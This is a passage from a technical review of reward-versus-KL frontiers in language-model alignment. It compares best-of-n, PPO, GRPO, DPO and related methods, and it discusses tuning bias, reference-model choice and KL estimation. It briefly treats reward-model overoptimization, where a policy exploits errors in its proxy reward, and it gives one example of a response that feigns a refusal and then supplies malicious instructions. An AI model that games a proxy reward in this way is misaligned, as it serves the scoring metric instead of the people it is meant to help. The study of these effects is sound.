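The PPO value for TL;DR comes from a run omitted from the paper's main plot because it was too noisy. The peaks occur at different KLs, so the table doesn't replace the curves. GRPO has a higher peak than PPO on both tasks, but in repeat runs with five random seeds, PPO had the larger area under its curve on both. A run's area can be larger because it covers a wider range of KL or because its reward is higher at a given KL.

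At the high end of the KL range, best-of-n matches the estimated limit partly because of how the limit is estimated. When λ is very small, almost all the weight falls on the best of the 10,000 samples, so the estimate approaches the average reward of the best of 10,000 draws, which is by definition the average reward of best-of-10,000. The agreement at moderate KL is better evidence that best-of-n is close to the limit, because curves estimated from 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly coincide there, so the batch size isn't determining the result.

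That agreement is an empirical result for these models and rewards. Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n approaches the optimal reward for long responses, but only for a model that picks each token independently and a reward that adds up over tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues credit *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) with showing that best-of-n stays off the exact reward-KL frontier at any finite n. The example with two reward levels is an exception. Best-of-n also does slightly worse when results are averaged over prompts, because it uses roughly the same KL on each prompt, whereas the optimal policy uses more on prompts where the responses differ widely in reward.

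The reason the trained methods fall short is less clear. The paper suggests that they see fewer samples per prompt than best-of-n does, or that rewards are poorly calibrated across prompts, but it leaves the question open. DPO's training never uses the reward model whose scores are plotted on the vertical axis, so part of its shortfall may come from aiming at a somewhat different target. PPO and GRPO optimize those scores directly, so their gaps are stronger evidence of an optimization problem.

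### The cost of drawing n responses

The axes of the Apple plots don't include compute. Best-of-n generates and scores n responses for every query, while a trained policy generates one. By the standard formula, reaching a KL of 2 nats takes about 20 responses per query, 4 nats about 150, and 6 nats about 1,100. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed an n of almost 10,000 to approach the limit at high KL, which they call impractical for deployment.

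Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, also say that comparing best-of-n with trained models is "not fully fair" for this reason. If compute were a third axis, best-of-n would no longer dominate the trained policies, because they need far fewer generations per query. The trained policies would all be on the frontier unless another low-compute method beat them.

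Taking compute into account can also change the ranking of two sampling methods. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing responses until one passes a reward threshold. Best-of-n has the higher win rate at equal KL, but rewind-and-repeat has the higher win rate at equal compute. For example, suppose a tenth of the reference model's responses pass. Rewind-and-repeat then takes 10 draws on average and beats a reference response 95% of the time, at a KL of 2.30. Best-of-10 wins 90.9% of the time, at a KL of 1.40. If the threshold is lowered so that rewind-and-repeat has the same KL as best-of-10, it wins 87.7% of the time and needs about four draws on average.

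A model can be trained to imitate best-of-n, so that the extra compute is spent once in training rather than on every query. Gui and colleagues do this by fine-tuning on the best and worst of each set of n samples. On a dialogue task with n = 8, their model had a much higher win rate than other trained models whose response length had changed equally little. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed another such method in *BOND* (2025). Neither paper settles whether an imitator can match best-of-n at high KL, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues list achieving optimal trade-offs without heavy inference compute as an open problem.

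### Optimizing one reward and evaluating with another

The limit assumes that the same reward is used for optimization and evaluation. The Apple experiments used one reward model per task for both, so they don't test what happens when the two rewards differ. A method at the limit gets as much reward as possible for its KL, including any reward the model gives by mistake. Aminian and colleagues make the same objection to claims that best-of-n is nearly optimal, since best-of-n's results depend on the quality of the proxy that selects the response.

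Extending the two-reward example shows the size of the problem. In the extended example, the original reward is a proxy for a gold reward. Each approves a tenth of the reference model's responses, but only half of the responses approved by one are also approved by the other. The optimal policy for the proxy at λ = 0.5 still gains 0.351 in proxy reward. Its gold reward rises from 0.1 to 0.256, a gain of 0.156, while a policy optimized for the gold reward could have gained 0.351 at the same KL. The proxy-optimized policy is therefore on the limit in the proxy plot but reaches only 44% of the limit in the gold plot.

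The covariance formula also covers this case, because the reward in the covariance can differ from the one in the exponent. Anyone with gold scores for the reference samples can therefore predict, without training, the gold reward of the optimal proxy policy at each λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using these predictions to choose between candidate reward models. Their analysis also shows why overoptimization occurs as the penalty weakens. The proxy's error multiplies a response's weight by exp(error/λ), so halving λ squares the factor by which an overrated response is favoured.

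Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent. The paper proves that, with bounded rewards and errors that average to zero, the gold reward approaches what direct optimization would give, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. Shared errors do not average out, and they are likely because developers often fine-tune all the models from the same base model.

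### Win rate and expected reward have different frontiers

Many papers put win rate on the vertical axis instead of average reward. Against the reference model, a response's chance of winning depends only on its rank among the reference model's responses. Gui and colleagues show that the best policy for win rate is therefore

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(c·Q(y))

where Q(y) is the response's quantile, the share of reference responses that it beats, and c sets the KL. This is the earlier solution with rank in place of reward. If no two responses tie, the resulting curve is the same for every prompt, reference model and reward model. A win-rate plot judged by the reward model used for selection therefore always has the same ceiling.

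Best-of-n comes very close to that limit. Without ties, it wins n/(n + 1) of its comparisons, because the reference model's single response has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best of all n + 1 responses. For n = 2, the win rate is 66.7%, and the maximum at the same KL is 67.6% by Gui and colleagues' formulas. For n = 4, the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%.

No such guarantee exists for average reward. Suppose the reference model's responses earn rewards of 0, 1 and 10 with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. The table shows three policies with the same KL, 0.137 nats. Ties count as half a win.

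| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 10 | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (KL 0) | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.40 | 50.0% |
| Best-of-2 | 25% | 56% | 19% | 2.46 | 63.5% |
| Optimal for win rate | 26% | 52% | 22% | 2.69 | 63.7% |
| Optimal for average reward | 37% | 34% | 29% | 3.20 | 60.4% |

Best-of-2 almost reaches the highest possible win rate for its KL divergence but gets only 59% of the possible gain in average reward. It doesn't take into account how much better a reward of 10 is than a reward of 1, while the policy that maximizes average reward does. When rewards take only two values, win rate is a linear function of average reward, so maximizing one also maximizes the other.

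The case for win rate starts from Gui and colleagues' argument that if people only say which of two responses they prefer, the data determine the order of the rewards but not their sizes. Replacing the 10 in the table with a 2 preserves every preference and every win rate but reverses the ranking by average reward. The policy optimal for win rate now averages 0.96, and the policy that had been optimal for average reward averages 0.91.

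Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a more formal argument. They require an evaluation to rise whenever the probability of being preferred rises, and to weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only win rate meets both conditions, if "win rate" includes averages of any increasing function of the preference probability. This definition includes average reward when the Bradley-Terry model holds, because one such function makes the two equivalent up to a constant. But Bradley-Terry is a strong assumption. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time, which may not be true of real preferences.

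The choice of axis can reverse a theoretical conclusion. Huang and colleagues found best-of-n suboptimal for expected true reward and proposed a regularized version. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead measure results by win rate, and the reward model's error by how often it misorders a pair of responses. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, while Huang and colleagues' regularized version is not. Too large an n still leads to overoptimization, so Sriraman and Block propose a different regularized version that avoids it.

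Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue for using average reward rather than win rate. A response that opens with a token refusal and then gives the malicious instructions anyway might beat one that gives them outright, though it is still unacceptable. A model can therefore have a high win rate against a dangerous reference model and still behave dangerously. Win rate also counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one, which is a serious defect in a safety evaluation.

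This argument holds only if the size of a reward is meaningful. It works well for rubric scores, where each point stands for a stated requirement, but it is weaker for the Apple experiments, whose reward models learned from pairwise preferences. The paper criticizes such models for not capturing how much better one response is than another. Its appendix describes data in which people compare helpful answers with each other and refusals with each other, but never an answer with a refusal. A reward model could then add any constant to the rewards of all refusals and fit the data equally well. The choice of constant would affect both the average reward and the win rate of a policy that refuses more often, so neither axis is reliable unless people also compare answers with refusals.

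## DPO's frontier claim and later comparisons

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they avoided an unreliable reward by testing the method on a film-review task whose reward they defined themselves. They reported that DPO had "by far the most efficient frontier" of reward against KL, ahead of PPO. Later comparisons disagree about how DPO ranks, partly because the methods received different amounts of tuning.

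### The film-review experiment

The task was to continue the opening of an IMDb film review so that the review was positive. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews and sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and its scores determined the preferred continuation in each of the six pairs per opening. DPO trained on these pairs, and ordinary PPO used a reward model fitted to them. A third method, PPO-GT, optimized the classifier's score directly.

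The sweep of 22 runs used four values of β for DPO, from 0.05 to 5, and four KL targets for PPO, from 3 to 12 nats. Unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, was run with four values of its coefficient. Plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses has no comparable setting, so the researchers varied its random seed. The plot includes both early checkpoints and finished models. Because each DPO run had a different β, the experiment doesn't show how much two runs with the same β would differ.

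DPO had the highest reward at every KL, even against PPO-GT, which optimizes the true reward. If PPO-GT had solved its objective perfectly, it would have been on the best possible curve, and no method could have beaten it. Because PPO-GT doesn't use a learned reward model, DPO's lead over it must come from PPO optimizing poorly rather than from reward model errors. This comparison is the most informative one because it separates those two explanations, which requires a known reward.

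For the same reason, the result depends on how well the researchers ran PPO. They tried two versions of PPO-GT, one off the shelf and one with normalized rewards and further tuning, and DPO beat both. A better PPO might have closed the gap. Beating PPO also doesn't mean that DPO is near the best possible curve. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, all the trained methods fell far short of that curve.

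A sentiment classifier also doesn't check whether a review makes sense, so the KL axis has to serve as a proxy for every quality except positivity. On the more realistic summarization task, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Those figures support DPO, but they don't extend the frontier claim because they have no KL axis.

### P3O and a different ranking

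In the same year, *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reported frontiers on which DPO did worse. Its method, P3O, samples two responses to each prompt and updates the policy according to the difference between their rewards. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the update, as it should be, because preference data can't determine that constant. PPO lacks this property because its value network has to learn the constant.

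On Reddit summarization with a 6-billion-parameter model, DPO had 25% more KL than P3O at the same reward. Wu and colleagues also found that DPO was less KL-efficient than PPO, although DPO could reach a higher reward. This contradicts the film-review result, where DPO dominated PPO.

The two experiments differ in the version of DPO, the reward measure and the tuning. Wu and colleagues tested an online version of DPO, which generates new pairs during training and labels them with a reward model. Their vertical axis was that same model's score, which is a proxy and not a ground-truth reward. They tried five learning rates for PPO, kept the one with the best frontier, and reused it for P3O and DPO. This gave PPO an advantage over both. It may also have helped P3O against DPO, because P3O is a policy-gradient method like PPO and so is more likely to work well at the same learning rate.

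Wu and colleagues then compared the highest-reward checkpoint of each method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. DPO had a reward of −0.298 at a KL of 12.01, and P3O had −0.302 at 9.83. Neither dominates the other, but DPO's KL was 22% higher for only 0.004 more reward. DPO won 49.5% of its comparisons with P3O by the reward model's scores and 45.4% by GPT-4's judgments. The reward model apparently rated some features of DPO's answers more highly than GPT-4 did, which would fit mild overoptimization. Choosing checkpoints by proxy reward makes this more likely, since it favours those most heavily optimized for the proxy. An earlier DPO checkpoint, at P3O's KL, would have made a better comparison.

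In a side experiment with P3O, larger KL penalties slightly improved the frontier but lowered the final reward. That improvement was measured with a proxy reward, and Gao and colleagues saw a similar one in 2022 that disappeared when they measured the gold reward instead.

### Online and offline training at equal KL

In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training, varying only the source of the responses. Both algorithms used the IPO loss, which pulls the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' log-probability ratios toward a fixed target. The online algorithm had no extra information about the gold preferences, because its labels came from a preference model trained on the same pairs that the offline algorithm used directly, but it still did better at equal KL.

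They then tested whether the online algorithm did better simply because it saw a wider variety of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them. On three of the four datasets, the offline frontier hardly moved. On the fourth, from Chatbot Arena, it came close to the online one. Without shuffling, the saved data reproduces the online run almost exactly, so the order of the pairs matters. The policy seems to learn most from responses like those it currently produces. An offline policy trained on pairs from fully trained, high-scoring policies improved only slightly on the starting model.

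If online training is generally better, the contradiction over DPO is harder to explain, because Wu and colleagues' online DPO should have looked stronger against PPO than the original offline DPO did, but it looked weaker. The likelier explanations are differences in quality between the two PPO baselines and the change from a true reward to a proxy, but no experiment has separated their effects.

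*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that predict protein structure. It plots performance against the number of calls to an oracle, a resource-intensive procedure for scoring a predicted structure. With 1,000 calls, online DPO reached an average structural-similarity score of 0.708 (1 is a perfect match), while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. With 100 calls the two scored about the same, so a study limited to that budget would not have shown the gap. The result covers a single protein, but each average comes from five random seeds and has an error bar.

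### Eight offline methods in one pipeline

After DPO, researchers proposed many offline alternatives, usually reporting that the newest method performed best. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) compares eight of them using the same training pipeline. Each method started from the same fine-tuned model, trained on the same preference pairs, and was tuned over a grid of at least six β values and, with some exceptions, four learning rates.

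Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, originally combine fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and have no β. To fit them into the comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the fine-tuning into a separate stage and added a β that scales the preference scores, with β = 1 giving the original preference loss. They chose the best learning rate at β = 1 and then tuned β. They tested the effect on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a GPT-4 model to compare answers with a baseline's and corrects the score for length. Tuning β raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate by 8.27 points for ASFT and 3.46 for ORPO. On Reddit summarization with a 3-billion-parameter model, ASFT gained 43.4 points.

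The table shows the tuned results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the number of combinations of β and learning rate in each method's grid.

| Method | Type of loss | Best win rate (%) | Mean of best three settings (%) | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.18 | 27.07 | 18 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.65 | 26.99 | 7 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.82 | 26.16 | 18 |
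| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.25 | 25.67 | 24 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.19 | 22.75 | 24 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.15 | 22.52 | 28 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.21 | 22.51 | 36 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.82 | 20.26 | 24 |

The best and worst scores differ by 7.43 points, which is less than ASFT gained from tuning β. ORPO's rank also depends on tuning. If its 3.46-point gain brought it to the peak score in the table, ORPO scored about 24.8 before tuning, which was lower than DPO, and higher than DPO afterward.

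Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted win rate against KL. They describe the frontiers as overlapping within their confidence intervals, and there is little reason to prefer one of the four pairwise methods over the others. But the peak scores of the pairwise and pointwise groups differ by 5.13 points on average, while the reported standard deviation of a single score is about 0.8.

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, while a pointwise loss pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. If a model scores the preferred response 3 and the rejected one 1, adding the same amount to both leaves a pairwise loss unchanged. ASFT's pointwise loss, however, would fall if both scores dropped, even though the order is already right. Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise methods waste capacity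 on such shifts. That would matter most on moderately difficult tasks, where the model has enough capacity to make the shifts but not enough left for the hard pairs.

The results mostly fit this account. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the pairwise and pointwise methods had similar AlpacaEval 2 win rates, 0.49 points apart. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. On mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked without a judge, the two groups were close at 7 billion parameters. At 14 billion, the pairwise methods averaged 31.5% to 32.8% and the pointwise ones 30.8% to 31.0%.

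A permutation test gives p = 0.014 for the difference at 8 billion parameters. There are 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, and only the actual split produces a gap this large, so p = 1/70. This confirms that the four best methods were all pairwise, but the test does not account for variation between training runs.

The grids were not quite equal. SimPO had only one learning rate at this model size, while DPO and IPO had three. By the table's counts, the pointwise methods had 112 settings and the pairwise methods had 67. The pointwise methods lost despite the extra tries, which strengthens the result. The learning rates are a bigger concern, because Cal-DPO, APO-Zero and NCA all did best at the lowest rate in the grid, and DPO and IPO did best at the highest. Better rates may lie outside the grid, so the gap between the groups could be somewhat larger or smaller than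 it looks.

### How to move a frontier without a better method

The simplest way to bias a comparison is to tune one method more than another. A new, carefully tuned method compared with ASFT at β = 1 would start with a lead of about eight points, whatever its merits. Using the baseline's published settings doesn't prevent this. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 for DPO by default, but the best value for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.003, over 30 times smaller.

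Even with sensible settings everywhere, a method with more runs can gain a large advantage from luck alone. Suppose methods A and B are equally good, and each measured reward is the true reward plus independent random noise. In some range of KL, A has 20 runs and B has 5. Each of the 25 runs is equally likely to come out highest, so A has the highest measured reward 80% of the time. Across four such ranges, A leads in all of them 41% of the time, and B 0.16% of the time. A reader who sees A's curve above B's everywhere would naturally conclude that A dominates.

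With normally distributed noise, the best of 20 runs is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of 5 is 1.16 above it. A's apparent lead is therefore about 0.7 standard deviations. Noise in the KL estimate has a similar effect, because a run whose KL is underestimated by chance is plotted too far to the left.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the eight-method comparison. If all of a method's settings were equally good and the scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.8, NCA's 36 tries would raise its best score by 1.7 points and SimPO's 7 would raise its best by 1.1. This 0.6-point difference is far smaller than the gap between the groups, but it equals the gap between ORPO and SimPO, which rank first and third by best score.

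Picking checkpoints by their scores on the test prompts adds to the problem. If researchers report only the highest test score among a run's 50 checkpoints, that score partly reflects luck. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each β by AlpacaEval 2 score, the same score that they plotted. The group result probably still holds, since it also appears on two other benchmarks, ArenaHard and MT-Bench. The usual remedy is to choose on one set of prompts and report on another. This removes luck in the measurement but not in the training. A fortunate random seed can produce a model that really is better on any prompts, even when the method is no better, and only repeated training runs would reveal this.

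Plotting only the best run doesn't show how unusual that run was. ORPO has the highest single score in the table, but its average over three settings is the lowest of the pairwise methods, with a standard deviation of 2.28 points across those settings. IPO's best score is 0.07 points lower than ORPO's, but its average is 1.4 points higher. A developer who can do only a few runs might reasonably choose IPO.

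Missing or incomplete error bars are common because training is expensive. Each setting in the eight-method comparison took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, and the whole project used about 651 GPU-days. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses one training seed for its main comparisons, citing cost. In one comparison on 224 prompts, a new variant scores 60.27% against DPO and an existing rival, β-DPO, scores 57.59%, a difference of six prompts. Each percentage has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the order of the two could easily change with another set of prompts. The paper's strongest variant, at 64.73%, has a clearer lead over DPO, and the 95% interval for its reward advantage is well above zero. Because that interval comes from one seed, it can account for the choice of prompts but not the variation between training runs.

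### When equal budgets are unfair

Giving every method the same number of runs may not make a comparison fair, because methods have different numbers of settings. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a two-stage search meant to be fair. The first stage fixes the learning rate and tries seven values of β for DPO. SimPO has a second setting, γ, which sets a target margin between the two responses, so it gets 12 combinations. The second stage tries four learning rates with each method's two best options from the first stage. In total, DPO gets 15 combinations and SimPO gets 20. Cutting SimPO to 15 would make the budgets equal but its search less thorough.

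Methods also differ in how sensitive they are to their settings. For example, one method might score 20 at any reasonable setting, while another scores 22 in a tenth of its range and 15 elsewhere. If researchers pick settings at random, the second method's best score averages 18.3 after 6 tries, 20.0 after 12 and 21.4 after 24. On average, the first method therefore does better when both get 6 tries and worse when both get 24, even though both comparisons are fair in the sense of equal effort.

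Gorbatovski and colleagues saw a mild version of this. Methods that score responses relative to a reference model were generally steadier across settings than those without one, but this didn't affect the best quality either kind could reach. Comparisons should still include sensitivity to settings, because it matters to someone who can do only five runs, even if it doesn't matter to someone asking which method is best after thorough tuning. Reporting the best score as a function of the number of runs would help both readers and need no extra training, since the runs already exist.

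Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes from one family over a dense grid of settings and found that DPO's performance depends strongly on settings such as the learning rate and β. Mahadik concludes that developers need to tune DPO for the particular model, dataset and evaluation. Validation loss takes the least compute to check, but the settings that minimized it were only weakly related to those that did best on benchmarks. Intermediate checkpoints were more useful as a low-compute signal of which runs were worth continuing. A fair sweep for DPO therefore has to score actual responses on held-out prompts, and a β borrowed from another paper is a weak basis for claiming that a new method beats DPO.

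## Which reference model the distance is measured from

The choice of reference model can bias a reward-KL plot, as uneven tuning can. Changing the reference shifts each point along the KL axis by a different amount, so it can change which method looks better without any new training.

### Two references, two winners

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards of 1, 0 and 2. Policy P gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and policy Q gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both policies earn an average reward of 1.0, so the one with the lower KL dominates.

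| Reference model | KL of P | KL of Q | Dominant policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.37 | 0.11 | Q |
| (0.25, 0.4, 0.35) | 0.01 | 0.27 | P |

The first reference rarely gives the third response, and P makes that response four times as likely, which accounts for most of P's KL from that reference. The second reference gives the third response 35% of the time, so P is almost identical to it. Q is farther from the second reference because it makes the first response 2.4 times as likely as that reference does.

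For any policy π and two references A and B, the difference is

KL(π ‖ A) − KL(π ‖ B) = E[ log B(y) − log A(y) ], with y drawn from π

A policy's own probabilities cancel in the difference between its distances from two reference models. Anyone with saved responses from each policy can therefore convert a whole plot from one reference to the other by scoring those responses under both reference models. If the ranking stays the same, it does not depend on which of the two references is used.

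### References that move during training

In practice, the second reference is often a later version of the first, because some methods update the reference during training. The KL from the updated reference can then be very misleading. For example, with the same three rewards, we can start from the reference (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), find the exact optimal policy for a penalty of β = 1, make that policy the new reference, and repeat.

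| Round | Reward | KL from the original reference | KL from the current reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 1.43 | 0.12 |

Each round dominates the one before when the horizontal axis shows KL from the current reference, but no round dominates another when it shows KL from the original reference. All three policies lie on the best possible curve from the original model, and a fixed reference would give the same three policies at β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

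Adding up the KL from each round does not give the total either, since 0.22, 0.19 and 0.12 sum to only 0.53. For small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance, so ten equal steps in a straight line each have about a hundredth of the full KL and add up to only about a tenth of it. The blended KL that an earlier paper plotted for its method, DAR, has the same problem to a lesser degree.

The two best-known experiments with moving references avoid this mistake by plotting KL from the original fine-tuned model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) updates the reference in DPO, IPO and KTO, an offline method that trains on single responses labeled good or bad instead of on compared pairs. The soft update blends the policy's parameters into the reference after every step, with a weight α on the policy. At α = 0.6, about 94% of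 the reference comes from the latest three versions of the policy. The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps.

The updates help because DPO's gradient for a pair shrinks as the policy separates the preferred response from the rejected one by more than the reference does. Updating the reference brings the gap between the two models back toward zero and restores the gradient. Gorbatovski and colleagues also argue that ordinary DPO tends to lower the probability of both responses and shift it to text unlike the training data. In their dialogue experiment, the versions with updates kept both preferred and rejected responses more probable than DPO did at the same KL from the original model.

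The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model that the researchers fine-tuned before alignment. The updates use α = 0.8 or τ = 32.

| Method | Fixed reference (%) | Soft update (%) | Hard update (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |

DPO and IPO gain a lot from the updates, but the comparison favours the updates. The fixed-reference scores come from an earlier paper, while α = 0.8 and τ = 32 gave the best DPO and IPO scores in a sweep on the same benchmark. At α = 0.1, DPO with updates scored 17.2%, which is lower than its fixed-reference score. In the later eight-method comparison, the same group tuned β and got 26.8% from DPO and 28.2% from IPO with a fixed reference. That comparison used Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3, but the training datasets were the same.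 Better tuning of β might therefore have produced much of the gain in the table.

The quality-KL plot is better evidence because it varies β for both the fixed and the updated versions. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and had GPT-4 rate its responses from 1 to 10 on qualities such as coherence, correctness and helpfulness. The versions scored about the same at low KL, but at higher KL the fixed-reference methods declined sooner and the updated ones reached a higher peak. Lowering β alone did not produce the same improvement. However, the researchers chose α and τ for the plot partly because those values had done well on the same ratings, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated.

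In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) use a running average of the policy as the reference in online training. Each step moves the average 1% of the way to the current policy, so it trails the policy by roughly 100 steps. They then merge the parameters of separately trained policies and interpolate the result back toward the starting model. Varying the interpolation weight traces a frontier without further training. They can repeat the procedure from a point on that frontier.

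In the researchers' test of the moving reference alone, runs with a fixed reference and β = 0.1 levelled off at a reward of about −0.62. With β = 0.01, the fixed reference matched the moving one at low KL but levelled off at about −0.46, while the moving reference reached a higher reward. The researchers stopped any run that reached a KL of 200 nats. The run without a penalty reached that limit after about 1,000 of the planned 9,000 steps.

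Ramé and colleagues say that their reward model is accurate only at low KL, so they also compared their model's responses side by side with those of other models. The reward-KL frontier improved in each of five rounds, but by less in the later ones. The preference score against Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, rose from 0.13 after the first round to 0.18 after the third, then was 0.16 after the fourth and 0.17 after the fifth. A score of 0.5 would mean "slightly better" on every prompt. The last two rounds therefore improved the frontier without making the responses noticeably better.

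*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of why moving references help. It measures a policy by its coverage, the average number of samples needed to draw a best possible response. The paper constructs a case in which the starting model needs at most six samples, but basic policy-gradient training makes the best response exponentially rare before recovering it, even as the average reward rises throughout. This can happen because a common, fairly good response gains probability faster than a rare, excellent one.

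A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty has little effect until the best response has almost disappeared. Resetting the reference to the latest policy allows a strong penalty in each round, because the policy only has to improve a little before the next reset. Huang and colleagues prove that several methods with resets, including simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, avoid the collapse when training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features.

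The proof is a good reason to move the reference during training, but not to measure the finished model's KL from that moved reference. The only measure of a policy in the theory is its reward, which is assumed to be correct, so the theory doesn't account for overoptimization.

### Methods without a reference

SimPO and ORPO have no reference model in their losses, yet the eight-method comparison plots both by their KL from the fine-tuned model. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that SimPO can be treated as if its reference were uniform, with every token equally likely. SimPO averages log-probabilities over a response's tokens, so a uniform reference would add the same constant to the scores of both responses in a pair, and the constant would cancel out. But staying close to a uniform model means keeping outputs varied, which is a different goal from staying close to the fine-tuned model.

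ORPO compares the odds of the two responses, π/(1 − π), and nothing in its loss keeps the policy close to the starting model. In DPO, a large enough β keeps the KL near zero, but in the odds-based methods, ORPO and ASFT, β only scales the updates. Their curves don't begin near zero KL even at high β, so the plot can't show how they would perform under a tight KL limit. A shorter run or a lower learning rate might produce points in that range.

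Including SimPO and ORPO is fair if KL describes a property that users want in the finished model, since it then doesn't matter whether training controlled it. It is less fair if the plot is meant to show how efficiently each method uses a KL budget, because neither method's training objective penalizes KL. ORPO's original one-stage form also has no separate fine-tuned model to measure from.

### Direction, length and prompts

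Even with an agreed reference model, "KL" can refer to different numbers, depending on which model comes first. Lambert explains that the usual RLHF penalty is KL(π ‖ π_ref), which heavily penalizes the policy for giving responses that the reference model would rarely give. The opposite order, KL(π_ref ‖ π), penalizes the policy for no longer giving responses that the reference model often gives.

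The order matters most when a policy drops a behaviour entirely. With the first reference in the example, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), suppose a policy never gives the third response and scales up the other two in proportion. Its KL is 0.105 in the usual order, slightly less than Q's 0.109. In the opposite order, Q's KL is 0.117 and this policy's is infinite. The usual KL is therefore poor at detecting lost behaviours, since a policy can drop a tenth of what the reference model does and have a KL of only about 0.1 nats. *Learn Your Reference Model* uses the usual order in its training objective and the opposite one in its explanation of overoptimization, and labels the axis of its plot only "KL".

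Response length can also change the ranking. A policy with a KL of 0.05 nats per token and 100-token responses has a whole-response KL of 5 nats, while one with 0.03 nats per token and 300-token responses has 9 nats. The second policy is closer to the reference per token but further from it over the whole response. Lambert's example code sums over the tokens, which gives the whole-response KL.

Published values suggest that papers use both conventions. The KL axis in the WARP experiments extends to 200, while the main plots in *Learn Your Reference Model* stop at 0.4 or 0.5, for responses that are probably about 90 to 150 tokens long. Values that small look like per-token averages. If they are, the plots may understate the benefit of updating the reference, because DPO with updates generally gave shorter responses than ordinary DPO at similar KL. Measuring KL over the whole response would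 move the points for DPO with updates further left relative to those for ordinary DPO. The exception to the shorter responses was a soft-update run with a very small β, which produced long responses full of repeated words.

KL and quality may also be measured on different prompts. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured KL on the full dialogue test set but quality on 150 provocative prompts from it. A policy that changed mainly on provocative prompts would have a low average KL, even though the responses GPT-4 rated had changed a great deal. In the eight-method comparison, KL was measured on validation prompts and quality on AlpacaEval 2.

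That comparison also sampled the responses for its KL estimates at a temperature of 0.9 and from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. KL is defined over the policy's full distribution. Restricted sampling leaves out unlikely tokens, where two models can differ sharply, so the result is not strictly the KL between them. It may still be useful for ranking methods sampled in the same way.

### Noise in the KL estimate

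Nobody can compute the KL between two language models exactly because that would require summing over every possible response. The simplest estimate is the average log-ratio over sampled responses. It is correct on average, but an individual estimate can be far off and even negative, which the true KL can't be.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared estimators on GPT-2 models that write film reviews. They trained one model with DPO to write positive reviews and drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The KL was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the simple estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats across repetitions, which is small only because each estimate averages over 512 prompts. If the errors are independent across prompts, the standard deviation for a single response is about 3.6 nats, and an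 estimate from 50 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.5 nats.

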